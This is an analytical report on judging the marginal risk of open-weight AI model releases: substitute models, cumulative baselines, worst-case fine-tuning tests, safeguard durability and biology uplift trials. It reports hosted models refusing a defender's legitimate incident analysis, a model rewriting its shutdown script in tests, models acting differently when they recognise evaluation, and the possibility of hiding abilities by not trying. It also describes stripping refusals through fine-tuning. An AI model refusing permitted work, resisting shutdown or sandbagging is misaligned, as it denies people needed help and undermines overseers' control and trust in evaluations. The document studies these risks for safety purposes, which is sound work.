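For illustration, he sets the rate at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists without substitutes have a rate near zero. The table shows how much of the model's full usefulness to each group comes from the release after different periods.

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists without substitutes |
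|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 79% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| One year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Two years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

After a year, sophisticated adversaries would probably have had something equivalent without publication, so publication accounts for only 39% of their gain, compared with half of the defenders' gain and nearly all of the opportunists'. At these rates, withholding would hold back opportunists most, then defenders, and sophisticated adversaries least.

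Nobody has measured these rates. Commey chose them to illustrate the argument, and other choices reverse the conclusion. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Adversaries can also gain more despite finding substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. AISI's lag doesn't measure these rates, because it compares the release dates of models, and a group still has to obtain a model, get it running and turn its output into an attack or a working defence.

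The formula also leaves out how much each gain matters. A small gain for a group that could cause a catastrophe may outweigh a large one for thousands of careless pranksters. Commey therefore weighs the defenders' gain against both kinds of misuse and against losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. He compared four policies, from hosted access to almost unrestricted release, under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Hosted access was best in 7.7% of cases when he used narrow ranges for the assumptions and in 32.3% when he widened them. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose, and he does not treat them as probabilities.

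Much depends on whether safeguards that an expert could remove still deter opportunists. In his main example, Commey assumes they prevent 62% of opportunists' misuse. That may be too high for a popular model, because versions without the safeguards spread easily.

Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which fits theft better than open release. When another developer publishes a similar model, all three groups get it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model excludes such shared events. If strong open models appear every few weeks, opportunists' rate of finding substitutes is not near zero, and withholding one model delays them only until the next release.

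In the extreme case, an adversary already has an equivalent model, so withholding another one takes nothing away from that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Tse and colleagues likewise regard the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Hedlin applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, people would use Chinese ones instead, possibly with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason not to expect much from a ban in one country, but a weaker reason to publish any particular American model, which might be more capable than the Chinese ones or easier to run.

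### When hosted models refused to help a defender

A case from July 2026 shows that a hosted model can also be a poor substitute for an open-weight one for defenders. AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and find out what the agents had done.

The team first tried leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, and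 the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

The leading closed models were not an adequate substitute for an open one for this team on that day, however well they would have scored on a capability test. The incident is also a real example of the defensive benefit that supporters of open release often describe in general terms.

The incident is a single case, and nobody ran the same analysis on several models under matched conditions, so it does not show how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed or how often hosts block legitimate work. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That model need not be public. Commey suggests a provider could supply one privately to organisations it has checked, or relax its safeguards for identified investigators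 in an emergency.

The incident is no evidence that open release would have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own internal security tests, run with reduced safeguards, and mainly to a research model it had never released. The model behind the attack was therefore neither an ordinary hosted product nor one with published weights.

The benefits of a new release, like its risks, need to be compared with those of models that are already public. GLM-5.2 was already public when Hugging Face needed it, and defenders can keep using it. A developer that cites this case to argue for publishing its next model would have to show what defenders could do with the new model that they cannot do with GLM-5.2.

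### Small increases that add up

Comparing each release with the latest available models can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose developers accept any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over what is already available. Eight releases that each add the full 10% would more than double the expected harm without breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, in which each model looks safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

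Open weights make the problem worse because a published model stays in the baseline for every later release, whereas a host that gradually relaxes its safeguards and then sees harm can tighten them again.

Companies also have reasons to use their competitors' models as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under such terms, one careless company could lead many others to lower their standards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept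 weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

They also dispute the assumption that a second, similar model adds no risk. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. People can also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone. And a company may relax its safeguards without good reason because it overestimates a competitor's model or fails to notice the competitor's safeguards. This problem should be smaller when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can download and test it.

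Others object to the marginal-risk standard itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares the standard to the excuse "everyone else is doing it" and argues that normalising it discourages developers from agreeing not to build unacceptably dangerous systems at all. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises developers for judging releases against a baseline that keeps changing, without outside oversight.

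Despite these objections, marginal risk is still a suitable measure for a single release. If people can already download an equally capable and equally cheap model, withholding another one prevents little harm, however dangerous both models are. But a low marginal risk does not show that the existing level of risk is tolerable, so it does not prove that the new model is safe.

One solution is to also record cumulative risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the combined growth in capability should change the release threshold. Capability is easier to track than risk, but the two can diverge, for example if defenders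 improve faster than the models.

A developer could report two comparisons for each release, one with the best substitutes available that day and one with what was available on a fixed earlier date. The second comparison isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Compared with 2021, even a model much weaker than those people can already download might look too dangerous to publish, yet withholding it would achieve almost nothing. A large increase since the fixed date is mainly a reason for developers and governments to act together, by agreeing on limits for future models or strengthening society's defences. In the simulated network attack, the first comparison would put Kimi K3 six steps ahead of GLM-5.2. The second would give the total advance since the fixed date, which would keep growing even if each later model completed only one more step.

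## What can tests on the weights themselves show?

AISI and CAISI released their results on Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so the scores describe the model as Moonshot trained it. People who have since downloaded the weights can train the model further and may get more out of it. A test of the released version therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model could do after someone changes the weights.

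A model can score very differently before and after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model more practice in biology, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate expert score. The first score shows how the model responds to harmful requests, but almost nothing about what it knows.

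Besides fine-tuning a model, people can edit particular weights, compress it, merge it with another, or train a new model on its answers. Casper and colleagues point out that research on resistance to tampering has mostly studied fine-tuning, so less is known about the other methods. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases usable dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones. If so, tests of the released version are most misleading for the largest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous.

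Testers can remove these obstacles one at a time, and each kind of test leaves something out.

| Test | What the testers change | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Nothing, so the host's filters stay on | What people can do with downloaded weights, which come without the filters |
| Guardrail-free | They switch the filters off | Abilities hidden by refusals that are part of the weights |
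| Refusals removed | They also train the model to comply with harmful requests | Abilities that further training could add |
| Worst-case | They also train the model in the dangerous field and give it suitable tools | Whatever a better attacker or a later method could achieve |

Several expert groups now call for tests of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case requires this analysis. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such tests a crucial step before an open release. It also recommends full-access audits, in which auditors can work directly on the weights.

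Even a worst-case test does not establish a model's maximum capability, because someone better equipped may get more out of the model than the testers did. The result is a fair estimate of that maximum only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they have in mind. Published weights also stay in circulation, so the estimate has to hold against people who will have better methods in a few years.

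### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, was the first detailed public example of a worst-case test before an open release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least $1 million worth of computing, and who could collect specialised data. This adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption matters because a group that could build such a model would gain much less from the release.

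To play this adversary, the researchers used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then tried separately to maximise its abilities in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out a third category in OpenAI's safety framework, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model far from dangerous there and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

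The researchers used three open-weight models for comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

In biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. The table shows how the resulting model did on OpenAI's four tests.

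| Biology test | Expert score used as a baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Below o3 | No clear difference from any of the three |
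| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | The 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Below o3 | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model scored below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, even though it was trained specifically for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

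The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges in which it must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On harder, professional-level challenges held out for testing, the model improved only slightly, within the margin of error. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model, including o3, failed all five unless it received hints.

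Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to gpt-oss never having refused the cyber tasks, which left no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would eventually work, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A patient attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not.

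### How the results fed the release decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses this evidence to answer two questions. The first is whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

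Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for a 2026 conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited, without claiming it was zero. The 2025 version says the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

The evidence for the second answer is stronger. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them, which is the right direction for a safety test to err in. The exception is the troubleshooting test, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training.

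The first answer depends on OpenAI's threshold for "High", which it has not published. METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR had reason to ask because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI may therefore have placed o3, and so gpt-oss, below "High" largely because of a single test.

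METR's review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including the extra training on protocol errors. METR counted five of its six most urgent requests as met and the sixth, on the criteria, as partly addressed. But OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one passage about an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

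Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real adversary might do better than they did. Their training data were limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try to put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds a case outside the assumed threat, in which a biology start-up with a larger budget retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and publishes the result, which a malicious group could then use.

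### What later models have overtaken

The study's findings about gpt-oss may still be roughly right, but its description of what open models can do is out of date. In August 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network without hints. A year later, in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack described earlier. The two tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the later test was not easy. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported a test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

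The comparison with o3 is also out of date, because the best open models now trail the best closed ones by only months. A developer who showed today that its model was weaker than o3 would prove very little.

Extra cyber training hardly helped gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues attribute this largely to its general weaknesses at long tasks. A model that manages its time and tools better might gain much more from the same training, so each new model needs its own worst-case test, at least if it is capable enough for the result to matter.

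### How rarely developers report these tests

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most existing practices suit hosted models and miss the risks particular to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" instead. Only one family had been evaluated using all four of the practices they checked for, and most had been evaluated using none of them.

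In an earlier count, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately modified weights. None of the reports mentioned staged release or training designed to resist tampering.

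Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have run tests they did not report. The counts measure how developers test and report, so they do not show that the other models are dangerous. A small model far behind the best ones may not justify an expensive study. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer tested a model and found it harmless or nobody tested it. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

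A later example comes from Thinking Machines, an American developer that released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes fine-tuning versions of both to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on CBRN and cyber tasks. It found no new uplift, and the modified models remained comparable to open models that people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, one of them on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

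This supports the company's claim that Inkling added little, but less firmly than OpenAI's study supports the same claim about gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at the dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines also gives no scores, so readers can't verify the word "comparable".

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without guardrails

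OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran their worst-case tests themselves, whereas DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models in November 2026. Under the terms set out in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms are better than those METR had for gpt-oss. One possible conflict of interest remains, because Concordia wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models in the comparison.

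Concordia tested DeepSeek's model in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its predecessor from April and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than the best open model and the best closed one. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help people who lack the knowledge to troubleshoot laboratory work.

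When Concordia's testers kept adapting their prompts to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

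With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open models. For an open release, however, the results without guardrails are the ones that matter. Concordia similarly concludes that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

Even the unguarded results are a lower bound, because Concordia tested the model as a black box through an API. Its testers could switch off the added guardrails and use prompts to try to get around the model's refusals, but they did not examine modified weights. The assessment therefore cannot show how good the model would become at biology or hacking after training like the one OpenAI gave to gpt-oss. Tse co-wrote both the assessment and the framework published the same month, which calls that kind of test necessary for an open-weight release.

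The two best-documented cases have opposite strengths. OpenAI had full access to its model and the best available training methods, but it judged its own product against a threshold that outsiders could not see. Concordia could publish whatever it found, but it tested the model from the outside. An independent team with the weights, a training budget and the right to publish would have both strengths. This is roughly what the UK AI Security Institute means by a full-access audit.

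### Safeguards that might last

Worst-case tests would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survive further training. Researchers have tried to add them after a model's main training, by strengthening its refusals or by making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. But Casper and colleagues report that even leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

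Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. A developer's own claim of durability should therefore carry less weight until someone else has tried to break the safeguard. The methods that last longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

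Even a defence that survived thousands of training steps might not delay an attacker for long. Casper and colleagues estimate that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be the bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, so a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

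A more promising idea is to filter the data that the model first learns from, so that the knowledge is kept out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful material before training. The institute reports that this was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, without much loss of performance elsewhere. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

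OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology data but similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. On the positive side, the researchers suggested, an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

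These results need not contradict each other. Half of a large body of biology text may be enough for a model to learn from, while a model that has seen almost none of the dangerous material has too little to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it, and model documentation often omits how much data they removed. In the studies so far, filtering has worked best when it covered a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

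Filtering training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily infer without them. The company calls this a hypothesis and accepts that a model that reasons well might reconstruct what the filter removed. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to hinder attackers could make the model useless to defenders.

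Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies later. The model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. This may help a trained microbiologist more than a novice, who would first have to find the right paper. A model with little knowledge of biology may also be bad at finding that paper, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

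Developers may eventually have other options. Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, which a developer could hold back at release. Others are working on encryption that would let a model run only with permission. Tse and colleagues report that confining abilities has worked only at small scale and that nobody has demonstrated the encryption on a leading model.

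### How doubt about durability changes a risk estimate

An estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards depends on how long the safeguards last. Tse and colleagues therefore say that such estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should account for this when they report and use the estimates.

A simple example shows how much wider the range can become. Suppose that a model without safeguards would lead to 100 cases of misuse in a year, and that intact safeguards would prevent 90 of them. If a share p of would-be misusers get around the safeguards or obtain a version without them, the expected number of cases is

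10 + 90p

A host that monitors its users might be able to keep p between 5% and 15%, which gives about 15 to 24 cases. An open-weight developer might only be able to say that p is between 20% and 90%, so its estimate for the same model and safeguards would range from 28 to 91 cases.

For a popular model, the upper end is more realistic. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have appeared since its release. As p approaches 100%, the estimate approaches the 100 cases that the model would cause without safeguards. A developer who counts on refusals to prevent much misuse should have evidence that versions without them will be hard to find or run.

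Filtering the training data instead reduces what the model can do without safeguards, which is the 100 in the example. If filtering halved that number and attackers could not restore the missing knowledge, there would be 50 cases even if the refusals failed completely. Evaluators can check whether the knowledge can be restored by trying to restore it in a worst-case test.

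## How well do test results predict real harm?

The 100 cases of misuse in that example were an assumption. Tests of a model produce scores, such as the share of biology questions it answers correctly, and evaluators must judge what those scores imply about people's chances of causing harm. They rely mainly on four kinds of evidence, which cover different parts of the path from model to harm.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
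|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | What the model knows or can do alone, usually at one step | Whether a person could get that help and act on it |
| Expert probing | The most dangerous help a specialist can get from the model | How much a typical attacker would get, and how they would do without it |
| Controlled trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | Steps outside the trial, other kinds of actor and later models |
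| Incident records | Whole attacks by real people | Attacks that nobody noticed or traced to a model, and harms that have not happened yet |

Benchmarks are sets of tasks with known answers, so evaluators can easily repeat them on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in early 2025, even in the experts' own specialties. But specialists wrote the questions, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work.

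In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for the most harmful help a model will give. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, consider this useful for proving that a dangerous ability exists. Red-teaming cannot show how much the model would help non-experts in general, because it doesn't measure how they would do without the model.

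### Similar models, very different results

Two trials published in February 2026 show how much the answer can depend on the kind of test. Both compared novices who could use leading AI models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet.

The first study took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave participants eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs also beat experts who had only the internet.

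The second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

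The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with model access did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

Other results favoured the models. On one basic task, growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

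Together, the results suggest that the models helped somewhat, but much less than the computer-based trial might suggest. How people used the models may partly explain this. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### What held the novices back

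Some people took the laboratory result as evidence that hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text, is a lasting barrier to biological weapons. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, challenged this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after studying the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of one task that required no manual skill, in which participants had to choose which of the supplied components to combine, and how.

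In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had also requested wrong components, and the notebooks show that only 29 used the right components with a method that could work. Twelve people succeeded at the whole task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

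The models had often given wrong advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Nobody can know whether the people who received bad advice would have failed later anyway, but better models remove this barrier, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they believe the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgement of experienced scientists, but no trial has tested it.

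The laboratory trial's modest result may not apply to the open-weight models now available. The models in the trial were well over a year old by December 2026, and open-weight models have caught up with closed models released after the trial. People can therefore download models that are probably more capable than any the novices used.

### Trials of planning and hacking

The laboratory trial also left out several steps an attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, covered more of the steps by asking 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. In most scenarios, a lone attacker had $7,500.

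One group planned with a pre-release AI model from the start. A second had only internet search. A third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to improve their plans on the second day. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them revise one. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which came from people who had used the model.

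The researchers confirmed "material uplift" only if the model improved the same measure of plan quality in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Yet the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the area. So good instructions did not reliably make people's plans much better than those of people with a search engine.

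Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimated chances of success are expert opinion. The demanding definition of uplift also reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. In the chemical scenario, for example, the model came close to the limit for improving the practical side of existing plans, but this did not count as uplift. That trade-off is easier to defend for a hosted model than for one whose weights the developer cannot withdraw. After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and improved its filters, and the model then passed a repeat of the test. An open-weight developer would have to repeat the test without the filters.

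Cybersecurity tests, such as the simulated network attacks described earlier, can come closer to real attacks because testers can see whether an attack works. There is less evidence about how much models help human attackers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour hacking contest in which people worked with AI while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This comparison shows what people add to the AI, but measuring uplift requires a comparison with people working without AI. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent. A single case can show that AI can help a novice, but not how often it would.

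### When does a failed test count as good news?

David Krueger told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 February 2026 that tests can show danger but not safety (*Evidence*, 2026). He was talking about superintelligent AI, which he wants governments to prevent companies from building. Zhang, who wrote the threat-actor profiles, applied his remark to tests for misuse.

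If one tester gets a model to carry out an attack, the model can do it, but even if a hundred testers fail, someone with a better method might still succeed. Failed tests can lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. How much a failed test lowers it depends on how likely the test was to detect the danger if it existed, which statisticians call the test's power.

The laboratory trial had low statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

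Suppose someone thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect at all were equally likely, and that the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm. A doubling would produce a negative result 64% of the time, and no effect would produce one 95% of the time. After a negative result, the probability of a doubling would be

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The probability was 50% before the trial, so the result should change this person's mind only slightly. The same result from a trial with 90% power would have reduced the probability to about 10%.

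The confidence interval is more informative than the finding of no significant difference. At its upper end, models would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%. Whether that would be tolerable depends on how many people might try and what steps remain, which the threat model has to specify.

Krueger's claim that tests can show danger also needs qualifying for misuse. A high benchmark score shows that a model has an ability, but not necessarily that it will help a novice. For example, o3 outscored virologists but did not help novices finish the laboratory work at a measurably higher rate.

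Anthropic had the same difficulty that February with Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model outperformed its predecessor on a range of biology tests but was slightly less helpful to experts in an uplift trial. The experts' protocols still contained errors that would have made the protocols fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next CBRN threshold, which Zhang describes as help for moderately resourced state programmes. But it warned that clearly ruling out that threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

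One reason was that the model was approaching or passing the scores Anthropic used to rule out danger, a problem harder tests could help with. Anthropic also said it knew too little about threat actors and about how a model's abilities would translate into real risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Harder tests would not supply that information, and an open-weight developer is unlikely to have better access to it.

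How much each kind of evidence should count therefore depends on the claim. A well-documented incident is the best evidence that a model adds to harm, followed by a controlled trial, expert probing and a benchmark. For a weak model, a benchmark can be the best evidence in favor of release, because a model that lacks essential knowledge even after worst-case training cannot pass it on. If the model does well on benchmarks, a large trial with skilled users is more convincing, followed by probing by experts who have the weights and enough time. A lack of known incidents is the weakest evidence for release.

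### When the score itself is wrong

The calculation above assumes that testers saw what the model could really do, but their elicitation may have been too weak to get its best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental set of supporting software as with the standard one. In the computer-based biology trial, models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Such a result may be accurate for today's novices but underestimate what they could do with more practice or better tools.

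A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often. This matters most for tests of what a model is willing to do, so Concordia urged caution about its shutdown results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away a model's unwillingness, so for misuse the greater concern is a model that hides an ability by not trying. Testers with the weights can look for this by retraining the model or suppressing its recognition of the test, which they usually cannot do through an ordinary API.

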